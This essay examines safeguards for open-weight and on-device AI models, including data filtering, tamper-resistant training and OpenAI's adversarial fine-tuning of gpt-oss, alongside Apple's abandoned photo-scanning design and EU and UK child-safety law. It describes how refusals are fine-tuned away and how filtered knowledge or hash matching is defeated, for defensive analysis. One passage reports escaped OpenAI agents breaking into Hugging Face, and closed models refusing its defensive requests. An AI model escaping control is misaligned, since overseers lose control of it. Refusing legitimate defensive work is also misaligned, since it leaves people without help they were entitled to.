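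Suppose a company releases a model and later learns that it gives useful help with attacks on power stations. If the company hosted the model, it could search its logs for people who had asked about this, suspend their accounts, put a stricter classifier in front of the model, or withdraw it. None of this works on downloaded copies, because requests go to machines the company can't see and there are no accounts to suspend. The company can publish a corrected version, but users don't have to install it and can keep running the old one. They can also run the model without any filter that came with it, because the filter is a separate program. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the loss of these options as permanent.

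Refusals that the developer trained into the model remain after the handover, but anyone who holds the weights can remove them. A lasting safeguard therefore has to be a property of the weights that is hard to change.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

The most promising safeguard of this kind is to leave dangerous subjects out of the model's training data. There is then no hidden knowledge for a user to recover, so the user has to teach the model the subject from scratch.

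*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove texts on biology relevant to weapons. A keyword search kept every document with fewer than two terms from a blocklist, and a small classifier judged the rest. This filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the keyword search flagged, about 8 percent of the main training set.

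O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons research but harmless in itself. A model that always picked the longest answer would have scored 46 percent, so they removed the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. The filtered models did much worse than the ordinary one on the remaining questions, but about as well on other subjects. They did no better than chance on a harder version in which they couldn't compare the answers with each other.

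Then the researchers tried to undo the protection by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a chosen subject. The protection withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. Defences that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it undid one of the best of these added defences. Companies often fine-tune open models on their own documents, so they could accidentally remove a defence like this.

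Ten thousand steps still takes little computing. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing for one such attack costs about $50 if the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect the text to be the main obstacle, because the test questions and documents they used cost over $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material would require rarer expertise. If they are right, filtering is much better at stopping a novice with a graphics card than a state laboratory.

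Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that the user supplies. The filtered models answered well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. An agent with a search tool could find such passages itself, although a person could then find them too. A second defence, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous text and helped against supplied passages. But no combination of defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

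Filtering also doesn't seem to work on general behavior such as toxicity. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and got models that were sometimes easier to prompt into toxic replies. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies that a model can learn from anywhere in the data.

### When the missing data is public

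Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, studied a case where the attacker doesn't have to search for the data. Protein language models learn from amino acid sequences instead of words, and biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Their developers usually publish the weights. Some developers have left viral sequences out of the training data because such models might help somebody design a dangerous virus.

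The researchers trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering out viral proteins reduced performance on them but barely changed performance on other proteins. The effect grew with model size. Between the smallest and largest models, the filtered ones gained only 36 percent as much skill at predicting viral mutations as the unfiltered ones, but almost as much skill on other proteins.

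Fine-tuning on the missing sequences brought the lost performance back. For the largest model this cost between $47 and $79. The sequences are mostly in public databases, so the obstacle that O'Brien and colleagues were counting on wasn't there. The cost did rise with the size of the model, and could become substantial for much larger ones. (The tests measured predictions about viral proteins, and nobody yet knows how to convert those into a risk of harm.)

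Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone isn't a robust safeguard, and that developers may also have to control access to the models or the data. They are more hopeful about controlling the data, because removing one family of viruses from it mainly hurt performance on that family, which suggests that a model can't easily infer the missing data from the rest.

### Who still gets the full model

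Much dangerous knowledge is also useful. For example, a model that knows nothing about viruses can't help someone develop a vaccine. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, suggest that a developer could offer a filtered version to the public and a full version to trusted users. They were considering closed models, but a developer could also release the filtered version as a download.

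Training two large models is expensive, but *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train one model with removable parts. During training, text on virology mainly changes one added module, text on nuclear physics another, and so on. Deleting a module leaves a model close to one that never saw that text. This held for models of up to 5 billion parameters, and producing five different versions cost a fifth as much as training each one separately. A developer could then publish the model without its virology module and keep the complete one on its servers.

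The same tools can remove things a government merely dislikes. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that a keyword filter can remove a historical event from the training data, and a model-based filter can remove a viewpoint. Someone who quietly filters a public dataset can also influence every model that other developers train on it. Users of an open-weight model can at least fine-tune the missing history back in, just as they can restore missing virology.

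### Training that resists later changes

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) asked whether training could make a model actively bad at a subject, so that teaching it the subject later takes longer. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject because even small models learn some of it, and because biology is similar enough that unwanted damage would show up there.

They first removed the most medical fifth of the training text. In ordinary training, each step then changes the model's weights *θ* a little so that its prediction error *L* on the remaining text goes down. After every 50 such steps, they took one in the opposite direction, which pushed the error up on a sample of the medical text they had removed. In simplified form, with *η* for the size of a step and *c* for the strength of the suppression:

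ordinary step: *θ* ← *θ* − *η*∇*L*(remaining text)

suppression step: *θ* ← *θ* + *cη*∇*L*(removed medical text)

They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted how many tokens it needed before it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on everything.

| Method | Tokens needed, 113 million parameters | Tokens needed, 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
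| Filtering individual tokens | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning after training | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

At the larger size, the attack took 20 times as long with suppression as with filtering alone. Suppression damaged the model's knowledge of biology slightly more, but did little damage to its general knowledge. Unlearning, which tries to erase a subject from a finished model, added almost nothing.

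Two million tokens is only about 20 books, or roughly 0.01 percent of what the larger model read in training. The figure isn't directly comparable with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the models were smaller and the counting stopped at a different point. On medical exam questions, the suppressed model still scored below the filtered one after a longer attack, so the protection doesn't disappear at two million tokens.

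The advantage over filtering grew with model size, from 3 times the resistance in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. This trend is encouraging, but no one knows whether it continues in larger models. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max comes in a version with 2.4 trillion parameters, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. That is more than 2,000 times the size of the largest model in this experiment.

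### Testing a modified model before release

A developer that can't prevent users from modifying a model can still estimate, before release, how dangerous a modified version might be. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models in years. Developers had usually reported how often an open model refused dangerous requests, which is a poor measure of risk when users can remove the refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI instead built the most dangerous version of gpt-oss it could and tested that.

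They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but couldn't train such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing requests. They then trained it further in biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and in cybersecurity, on hacking competitions.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions the company wanted to answer. The first was whether the modified model would reach what OpenAI calls High capability, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known biological threat. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

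In biology, the modified model beat OpenAI's o3, a hosted model also below High, by one point on one of four internal tests and lost on the other three. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio put it about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 (a Chinese open model) with a browser. In cybersecurity, it fell short of o3. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that it hadn't reached High in either field. OpenAI released gpt-oss. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored about as well.

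The comparison was, if anything, biased against gpt-oss, because Wallace and colleagues didn't modify the rival models in the same way. They also found that OpenAI's partial filtering of biology data had achieved little. The company had roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, yet the model was about as good at biology as o4-mini, whose data the company hadn't reduced.

A test like this informs the decision to release a model but offers no protection afterwards. Attackers may find better training methods in a year or two, when the developer can no longer take the model back. The second question also has a weakness. If every developer compares its model only with what is already free, small advances can add up to a large one without any single release appearing to cause it.

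### Models built into phones

Phone makers also hand models over to users, but they keep more control than developers of open-weight models do. On Android, a service called AICore runs models for features such as summaries of recordings. According to Google's *About Android AICore*, the service updates the models in the background and keeps the old and new versions side by side for up to three days. Google can therefore replace a faulty model, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can't replace copies that users have downloaded. But Google can't review users' conversations, because personal data for these features stays on the phone.

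In their survey of AI on phones, Huang and colleagues divide the security problem into three concerns:

- The user governs the input, which may be fake, as with the skin-cancer app in the first section.
- The model resides on the device, where somebody can copy it or change it.
- The device has to confine the computation, so that other software can't watch or interfere while the model runs.

Taking apart an app on one's own phone is easier than tampering with a stranger's phone, which requires gaining access to it first. Copying the app's model can still endanger other people, because the attacker can use the copy to find inputs that fool the app on any phone. For many apps, the attacker doesn't even need to copy the model, because the developers adapted a well-known public one. One attack in the survey used similar public models to fool 38 of 53 Android apps. An attacker could also change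 a model that recognises traffic signs so that a particular sticker makes it misread them, and then distribute the altered app.

The survey reports what several defences achieve and what they cost:

| Defence | What it achieved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Disguising the model's weights (DynaMO) | Cut successful extraction of weights from 99 to 53 percent | 28 percent more memory |
| Tying the model to one app (MMGuard) | Stolen or altered models stop working | About 0.45 seconds at startup; worked for 37 of 43 apps |
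| Running a language model in a TEE (TZ-LLM) | Hides weights and conversations from a compromised operating system | 5 to 28 percent longer before the first word, then 1 to 5 percent slower |
| Watermarking the model (THEMIS) | Helps the developer prove theft afterwards | Up to 13 percent loss of accuracy; worked for 327 of 403 apps |

Disguising a model gives limited protection because the phone has to reassemble the real model to get correct answers, and an owner who can inspect the memory may recover it then. A check that ties a model to its app is itself code on the phone, so the owner can alter it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects the model better, but phones vary so much in their chips and software that few developers can rely on one.

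All of these mainly protect the developer's property, and none would stop a phone's owner from asking a harmful question. That seems tolerable for now because models small enough to run on a phone are far weaker than the ones on servers.

### What AISeal protects

On 7 October 2026, Google announced AISeal, a protected area for AI on Android (Ang and Jiang, 2026, *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI*). An assistant is more useful when it can connect a person's emails, messages and calendar, but an index of all these is also an attractive target for thieves. AISeal puts the index in a protected virtual machine, a separate computer simulated in software. pKVM, a small program that runs underneath Android, isolates the virtual machine from the rest of the phone. It is certified at SESIP Level 5 and, according to Google's *Android Security*, was the first security software for mass-market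 consumer electronics to reach that level.

Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise tomorrow's appointments. In the full design, the assistant searches the index and runs the model inside the protected area, and only the finished summary goes back to Android. Google designed the system to keep the personal data safe even if an attacker takes over the whole operating system. The attacker could presumably still read the summary once it appeared on the screen.

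AISeal therefore mainly protects the user's data, so an owner who secretly turned it off would mostly put their own emails at risk. It doesn't yet protect the model, because running Google's models inside it depends on a future connection to AICore. When that arrives, the isolation might also make the weights harder to copy, although Ang and Jiang don't present this as a goal. AISeal does nothing specific for third parties. It has no announced role in refusing dangerous requests or in catching wrongdoing by the phone's owner, unlike the image scanning in the next section.

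Chung and Badhe (2026), both of Google, argue in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* that running a model locally determines where the computation happens but little else, so it is not enough to protect even the owner's privacy. An assistant that prepares notes for a meeting might combine a calendar entry with a private email, infer that a colleague is ill, store the inference, and put it in a draft to the whole team. Sending the draft would disclose the colleague's illness even though the model ran entirely on the phone. People who share a device, or an employer that manages it, may also be able to see what the assistant has stored.

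Chung and Badhe examined the public documents for Apple's on-device models and its private cloud, for AICore, and for Microsoft Recall, which keeps searchable snapshots of a PC's screen. They rated each system from 0 to 3 on several kinds of control. All four scored 1 on limiting the data that a task can reach and 1 on keeping information from one part of a person's life out of another. The ratings are based on documents, so the products themselves may behave better or worse. A hardware seal wouldn't raise either score, because it keeps outsiders away from the data but doesn't determine which data the assistant should use.

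### The case for local models

The privacy argument for local models is still good. *AI Goes Off the Grid* (Sokhansanj, 2025) gives the example of lawyers, who risk losing the legal protection of a client's secrets if a cloud service records them. Hospitals have used local models to remove patients' names from radiology reports. A local model also works without an internet connection, and its user doesn't depend on a provider that may raise prices, withdraw the model or refuse to discuss a politically sensitive subject. AISI adds that some safety research, including work by its own staff, needs access to the weights.

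Hugging Face, which hosts open models, experienced this dependence directly when OpenAI's escaped agents broke into its systems. It asked leading closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it defended itself with GLM, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped this attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic also quoted in the article, calls that overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. On this view, the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

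AI companies disagree about open models. After the White House suggested in July 2026 that it might ban American firms from using Chinese models, 235 companies signed a letter against restricting open models. Google and OpenAI signed a day later. Anthropic has consistently argued that open models lack safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Its opponents reply that building a biological or nuclear weapon involves practical obstacles that downloading a model doesn't remove. That reply is much weaker for hacking, where the model can do most of the work.

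Looking at which models people run at home resolves part of the disagreement. Kimi K3, one of the most capable open models of 2026, is too large to run at home, so most of its users will rent a server or buy access from a company that runs one. Someone else will then hold their prompts. A lawyer who wants to summarise a contract in private may need only a small model. Keeping the most dangerous capabilities on servers would not affect that lawyer, but it would considerably hinder a security researcher or a company under attack.

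### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models by finding the first day a public closed model matched an open model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier in 2026, the research group Epoch AI had estimated the average gap at four months.

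The gap in hacking ability seems to be larger. AISI found in July that the best open model was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap at six to seven months. The general gap may soon grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports an estimate that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of tighter American controls on chips and better defences against distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. All these figures compare public models, and the leading companies have stronger private ones.

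In December, Ergo matched the score that Claude Fable 5, the model for which Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule, had reached in June. Less than six months after Fable 5, anyone could download a model with the same general score and keep no records. The two models may well differ in the abilities that worried Anthropic, since a general index doesn't measure those. Still, the comparison gives a rough idea of how long a check that runs on the operator's servers can restrict access to a given level of ability.

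A lag of a few months before open models match closed ones can help defenders. Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI report on its *Open-weight models* page that they gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that were public but hadn't yet reached users. For six releases, the model turned the fixes into working attacks at about $1,000 each. When users run the model on their own hardware, no provider can refuse or notice such a request. But a browser maker that knows an open model will soon be able to do this can shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it. AISI also describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

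The value of the delay depends on how quickly defences can be ready. Software companies can fix a lot in six months, so keeping the strongest hacking abilities on servers for that long is valuable, even though it only postpones the problem. Filtering probably helps less with hacking, because skill at attacking software grows out of skill at writing it, which users want. In AISI's tests of two leading open models, safeguards offered hardly any resistance. Defences against a new disease take much longer to build, so a six-month head start would achieve less. But dangerous biology is closer to the narrow, factual kind of knowledge that filtering removes best, so developers of open language models have good reason to leave it out, even if a determined expert can put some of it back.

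## Scanning for illegal images on people's phones

The phone protections in the previous section mostly guard the owner's data or the developer's property. In August 2021, Apple announced a system that would instead check the owners. iPhones would compare people's photos with a list of known images of child sexual abuse, and Apple would report anyone who had a collection of them. Apple never launched the system, but governments keep returning to the idea of inspecting pictures on the phone, and the EU and the UK were still working on laws about it in December 2026.

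### Apple's design, step by step

The check applied only to photos that a phone was about to upload to iCloud Photos, Apple's online storage. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) gives an outline, and a security review that Apple (2021) published the same month fills in the details:

1. Child protection organisations, such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), convert each known abuse image into a perceptual hash. Unlike an ordinary hash, it should stay the same when somebody crops the picture, shrinks it or turns it black and white. Apple called its version NeuralHash.
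2. Apple keeps only the hashes that at least two organisations, under different governments, have supplied. It encrypts this list and builds it into the operating system, so every iPhone has the same list and no owner can read it.
3. Before uploading a photo, the phone calculates its NeuralHash and compares it with the list. It uses a technique called private set intersection, which hides the result from the phone.
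4. The phone puts the photo's hash and a low-resolution copy into an encrypted "safety voucher", which it uploads with the photo.
5. Apple's server tries to open the voucher. The outer layer of encryption comes off only if the photo matches the list, and the inner layer only if the account has enough matches. Apple planned to start with a threshold of 30.
6. Once an account passes the threshold, the server checks the low-resolution copies again with a different perceptual hash. An Apple employee then looks at them. If they show abuse, Apple closes the account and reports it to NCMEC, which works with the police.

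The phone therefore does the comparison, but only the server can find out the result.

The inner layer depends on threshold secret sharing, which splits a key into pieces that are useless until somebody has enough of them. With a threshold of two, the key could be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each matching voucher would contain one point on that line. Apple would need two points to find the key, because a line through a single point could cross the axis at any height. A threshold of 30 works the same way with a curve that takes 30 points to determine. The phone also sends some fake vouchers, so Apple can't count the matches in an account below the threshold. In *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, the cryptographer Pinkas confirmed that information from such an account stays encrypted even if some of its photos show abuse.

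Apple was storing these photos anyway and could have scanned them on its servers, as other companies do. It argued that its own design was more private because Apple would learn nothing about photos that didn't match.

Hiding the result from the phone also made cheating harder, since an owner who could see it could alter a picture until it passed. But the owner could avoid the whole system by switching off iCloud Photos. Someone who had modified the phone's software could presumably also have made every voucher from the same harmless picture, and the vouchers would have looked normal to the server. So the design didn't meet Anderson's first requirement, that nobody can bypass the check.

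### False alarms

Perceptual hashing only finds copies of images that somebody has already identified. To find new ones, a scanner needs a classifier that judges what a picture shows, and these judgments go wrong more often. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent images, and people send a billion innocent images a day. The number of false alarms is

1,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000,000 a day

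If people also send 10,000 illegal images that day and the classifier catches 90 percent of them, then 9,000 of the 1,009,000 flagged images are illegal, fewer than one in a hundred. If a reviewer needs ten seconds for each image, keeping up would take about 350 full-time reviewers, who would spend nearly all their time looking at innocent people's private pictures.

Apple's system behaves differently because errors on single images are much rarer and no single match has any effect. Apple compared 100 million ordinary photos with NCMEC's list and got three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a rate of one in a million. If the errors are independent, a library of *n* photos has on average *λ* = *n* / 1,000,000 false matches, and as long as *λ* is small, the chance of at least 30 is about

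e^(−*λ*) × *λ*³⁰ / 30!

For a library of 100,000 photos, *λ* is 0.1. The chance of at least one false match is almost 10 percent, but the chance of 30 is about 3 in 10⁶³. Apple aimed to flag fewer than one account in a trillion by mistake. On these assumptions, it would meet that target even for a library of five million photos.

The threshold works this well only because false alarms on individual photos are so rare. With the classifier that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent photos, a library of 50,000 such photos would produce about 50 false alarms and almost certainly pass a threshold of 30.

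The assumption of independence is the weak point, because people take bursts of nearly identical pictures. In an extreme case, 10,000 photos would come in bursts of 30, and each burst would match as a whole or not at all. Each of the 333 bursts would then have a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, so the risk of reaching the threshold would be about 1 in 3,000, unless the system counted near-duplicates only once. Open Privacy's *ftpsi parameters* adds that outsiders know nothing about Apple's test photos except that about 500,000 additional ones were pornographic, and that NeuralHash may work differently on different kinds of image. The second hash and the human reviewer would probably catch such an error before Apple reported anyone.

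The threshold would have let some offenders go undetected. Apple would never have noticed somebody with 20 known images, or with thousands of new ones.

### Evading the scan and framing the innocent

Fourteen security researchers examined Apple's plan and the wider idea of scanning on phones. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Bugs in our pockets*, argue that it would do little against determined criminals and would make everyone else less safe. (This is Ross Anderson of Cambridge, who had no part in the 1972 Air Force report.)

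A criminal who owns a phone with a scanner in it can take the scanner apart. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), the first version of the paper, recounts that an early copy of NeuralHash was already in iPhones and that outsiders extracted it in barely two weeks. Within 48 hours of the copy's publication, people had produced pictures with the same NeuralHash as a chosen, quite different picture, along with a toolkit for making more.

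Offenders can also change an illegal picture so that it no longer matches. In experiments the paper cites, Jain and colleagues prevented a match for 99.9 percent of the images they tried, using nearly invisible changes. A scanner tolerant enough to catch the altered copies would flag far more innocent pictures.

An attacker could use the same methods to get somebody else reported, by sending them harmless-looking pictures whose hashes match the list. At the time, WhatsApp saved incoming pictures to the phone's photo library by default, and from there they could go to iCloud. The attacker would need to know the hash of an image on the list and how NeuralHash works. Apple hadn't published the algorithm, but the blog Educated Guesswork notes that attackers might extract it from the phone's software, and that Apple's promise of outside verification depended on researchers being able to extract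 it too.

Apple had a good answer to harmless pictures crafted to trigger a match. Its second hash was secret and ran only on its servers, so attackers couldn't test against it, and a human reviewer would see that the pictures were harmless. Neither safeguard helps if an attacker, or malware on the phone, plants 30 real abuse images, because the reviewer would correctly confirm what they show. People already harass journalists by sending them such images and then reporting the journalists. Abelson and colleagues acknowledge that planting images also works against scanning on servers, so moving the scan to the phone makes an existing danger worse.

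### Who decides what the phone looks for

Almost nobody is allowed to look at the images on the list because possessing them is a crime, so the public can't check whether the list also includes other images, such as a photograph from a protest.

Apple tried to make such an addition useless. A government would have to get the photograph onto the lists of two organisations in different countries. It couldn't send a special list to particular people, because every phone had the same one. Apple would publish a fingerprint of the list so that owners could check the copy on their phones against it, and auditors could confirm that Apple had added nothing. If the photograph still got through, Apple's reviewers would reject it, because Apple had told them to report only child abuse.

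The critics reply that governments can cooperate, and ask what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus both submitted a list. They also point out that these protections were Apple's own policies, which it could change under pressure, and that it had given in before. Apple moved Chinese customers' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company, and it removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store.

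In 2009, China required all new PCs to come with similar scanning software called Green Dam, which was advertised as a pornography filter. Green Dam also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement, and reported them to the authorities. It was so badly written that any website a user visited could take over the PC.

Abelson and colleagues expect pressure to widen the list in democracies too, often for sympathetic reasons. NCMEC also looks for missing children, so someone might propose adding face recognition to find them. A court could order that phones block intimate pictures posted by an ex-partner, and copyright owners might then ask for the same treatment. A small software change would extend the search from photos being uploaded to iCloud to every file on the phone, including private notes. Scanning on servers can also expand, but only to what people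 upload.

This prediction is about politics, so the quality of Apple's cryptography can't settle it. A government that can force Apple to change an existing scanner could perhaps also force it to build one, but Apple could resist an order to build one by arguing that the work was difficult and dangerous. That argument would be much weaker once Apple had a scanner on a billion devices.

### Why Apple withdrew

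Apple first tried to keep the plan. ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism* reports that, within weeks, Apple promised to use lists from several countries instead of NCMEC's alone and made the threshold of 30 public. Apple had postponed the launch by 4 September 2021 and dropped the system by 2023, according to update notes in *A (late) Layman’s Overview of the Technology Behind Apple’s CSAM Detection*. Abelson and colleagues praise Apple for publishing its design and for delaying the launch after the attacks on NeuralHash.

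Apple explained the decision in August 2023, in a reply to a child safety group that wanted it to bring scanning back. It made essentially the same arguments as the critics, writing that scanning everyone's stored photos would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit, and that searching for one kind of content could lead to demands to search for others.

### The case for scanning

Supporters of scanning can point to how little abuse a company reports when it doesn't look for it. In 2023, Google sent NCMEC about 1.47 million reports and Apple sent 267, according to *Europe Can Protect Children Online Without Surveillance or Age Bans* (Becheva, 2026). Becheva, who opposes mass scanning, attributes the gap to how hard each company looked, since the amount of abuse on the two services can't differ that much.

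Child protection bodies argue that the technology already works, though *Bugs in our Pockets* calls its promise an illusion. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British charity that collects reports of abuse images, wrote in 2025 that matching known images is effective, already in use and compatible with privacy (*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*, 2026). The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, says voluntary scanning helps to identify offenders and rescue victims (Bicer, *EU reinstates temporary rules allowing online child abuse detection*, 2026).

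The best-known reply from government technical staff is *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022), by Ian Levy of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and Crispin Robinson of the intelligence agency GCHQ. They found no reason why scanning on phones couldn't be safe in many situations. Because the list is secret, they suggested that child protection charities around the world jointly vouch for its contents, so that no single government could add to it. They also argued that the debate was too narrow, because sharing known images, grooming a child and paying for live abuse are different crimes that need different tools.

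The evidence about evasion weakens this case less than it first appears to. Jain and colleagues showed what a skilled attacker can do, but many offenders are careless. Google's reports come from services that people use for illegal images even though the scanning is no secret. A scanner on phones would probably catch careless offenders too, though it would miss organised groups that share a tool for altering images.

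The case is weaker for new images and for grooming, where an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse them. Detecting either requires a classifier, which could realistically produce the million false alarms a day. Abelson and colleagues say the European police agency Europol searches for about 5,000 words associated with drugs and guns. Running such a search on everyone's phone would flag hunters, journalists and novelists.

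### Warnings that stay on the phone

Apple announced Communication Safety on the same day as the photo scan, and kept it. The feature uses a classifier on a child's iPhone to recognise nudity in pictures that the child receives or is about to send. It blurs the picture, offers help and asks whether the child wants to continue, all without Apple learning of it.

In the original design, parents of a child under 13 could choose to be notified if the child went ahead after two warnings. Abelson and colleagues objected that these notices could reveal a gay teenager's private life to hostile parents, or let an abuser watch a partner. Apple removed the notices before launching the feature in December 2021.

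Google's counterpart is SafetyCore, which Google began installing on Android phones in late 2024. Apps can use SafetyCore to classify pictures on the phone itself. Google Messages uses it to blur pictures that may contain nudity and to warn users before they open or send them. According to Google, the results stay on the phone. Many owners discovered SafetyCore only after it was installed, and suspected Google of spying on them. They had no easy way to check, because SafetyCore is closed-source and Google can update it remotely. Apple had promised in 2021 that its classifier would change only with the operating system, where researchers could inspect it.

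A mistaken warning matters much less when only the user sees it. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, a child who sends and receives 20 innocent pictures a day would see an unnecessary warning about once every 50 days, and could dismiss it. Communication Safety can therefore use a classifier and act on a single picture, whereas Apple's reporting system needed a list of known images and a threshold. By the secret-switch test from the first section, these warnings are protection, because a user who turned them off would mostly be putting themselves at risk.

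Becheva wants to extend this approach to grooming. Software on the phone would recognise a dangerous pattern in a conversation and show the child a calm message, without telling anyone else. Telling the parents isn't always safe, since relatives account for more than half of the abuse material that one study assessed. Becheva concedes that whoever updates the software still influences what it looks for, and proposes that an independent body certify each update.

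There is little evidence that such messages work. Becheva cites ReThink, a tool with which teenagers about to post something hurtful changed their minds 93 percent of the time. But a child who trusts a groomer is in a very different position, and may ignore a warning that the groomer has told them to expect. Warnings also don't stop adults who trade images with each other, since neither wants to be stopped, so the authorities would still need reports from another source to find them.

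### The European Union's temporary exemption

EU law protects the confidentiality of private messages, so companies need an exemption to scan them. Since 2021, a temporary exemption has allowed them to look for child abuse material voluntarily. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a permanent regulation, which critics call "Chat Control", that would have let authorities order companies to scan even encrypted messages. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reports that the European Parliament and the member states rejected the client-side scanning in this draft.

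The temporary exemption expired on 3 April 2026, after the Parliament refused to extend it without restrictions. The EU restored it in July. tportal's *Kontrola chata* reports that 25 of the 27 member states voted in favour, and that 276 members of the Parliament wanted to reject it. The new version lasts until 3 April 2028. It excludes messaging services where end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied", according to The Brussels Times' *EU approves temporary law for online platforms to resume child abuse detection*. bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* explains that this rules out client-side scanning, which the old exemption had allowed. A person must also confirm each suspected case before a company reports it, which limits the harm from false alarms but requires somebody to look at the pictures.

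Negotiators had not agreed on permanent rules by the start of December. In November, at least nine member states wanted to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming. The Parliament wanted searches only for known images, only on the accounts of particular suspects, and only with prior approval. Its position would avoid most of the false alarms, because it limits how many people's pictures get scanned and what kind of error the scanner can make, but it would find only people the police already suspect.

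Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent law, but this became less certain in the last week of November. Ireland, chairing the member states' side, proposed making the exemption for voluntary scanning permanent. In exchange, it would accept detection orders aimed at individual users or parts of a service, according to HeadTopics' *Chat scanning*. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the Irish text also dropped the explicit protection of encrypted messages. The German Bar Association warned that this could lead to client-side scanning. The member states' ambassadors discussed the proposal on 2 December, and the final round of talks with the Parliament was due on 8 December. If those talks fail, the temporary exemption stays in force.

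### Britain's demand for controls on children's devices

The British government has focused on pictures that children take of themselves. In 2024, 91 percent of the online abuse reports the IWF dealt with included such pictures, and blackmailers often use them. On 8 June 2026, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, gave Apple and Google three months to stop children from sending nude images and threatened to change the law if they didn't (South China Morning Post, *UK’s Starmer gives Apple, Google 3 months*, 2026).

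Both companies made changes. Apple had already added age checks to its operating system, which helped to stop children from exchanging nude pictures through its own messaging and video apps. ETV Bharat's *UK Government Says Apple And Google Pledges On Child Safety Fall Short* (2026) adds that the companies also made progress on blocking nude images on children's devices instead of only blurring them. On 9 September, the government of Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, announced that this wasn't enough and that it would legislate. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026) sets out three principles for the law:

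- Nobody under 18 should be able to take, view or send a nude image, with any app or with the camera itself.
- The filter should be on by default, without any action by parents.
- The only way to remove the restriction should be for an adult to prove their age.

The government will reconsider if the companies do all this voluntarily. The Straits Times' *Britain to make Apple, Google block nude images on kids’ devices* (2026) reports that the National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children welcomed the plan, while the campaign group Big Brother Watch called it surveillance software with digital identity checks. In November, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Recent Developments Put Online Service Providers In The Firing Line* (2026) still described the legislation as in preparation. Separately, the regulator Ofcom announced duties for online platforms to detect known abuse images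 and, in some cases, new ones. CNA's *UK regulator orders tougher action on child abuse material* reports that Ofcom expects the duties to start in early 2027, subject to Parliament's approval.

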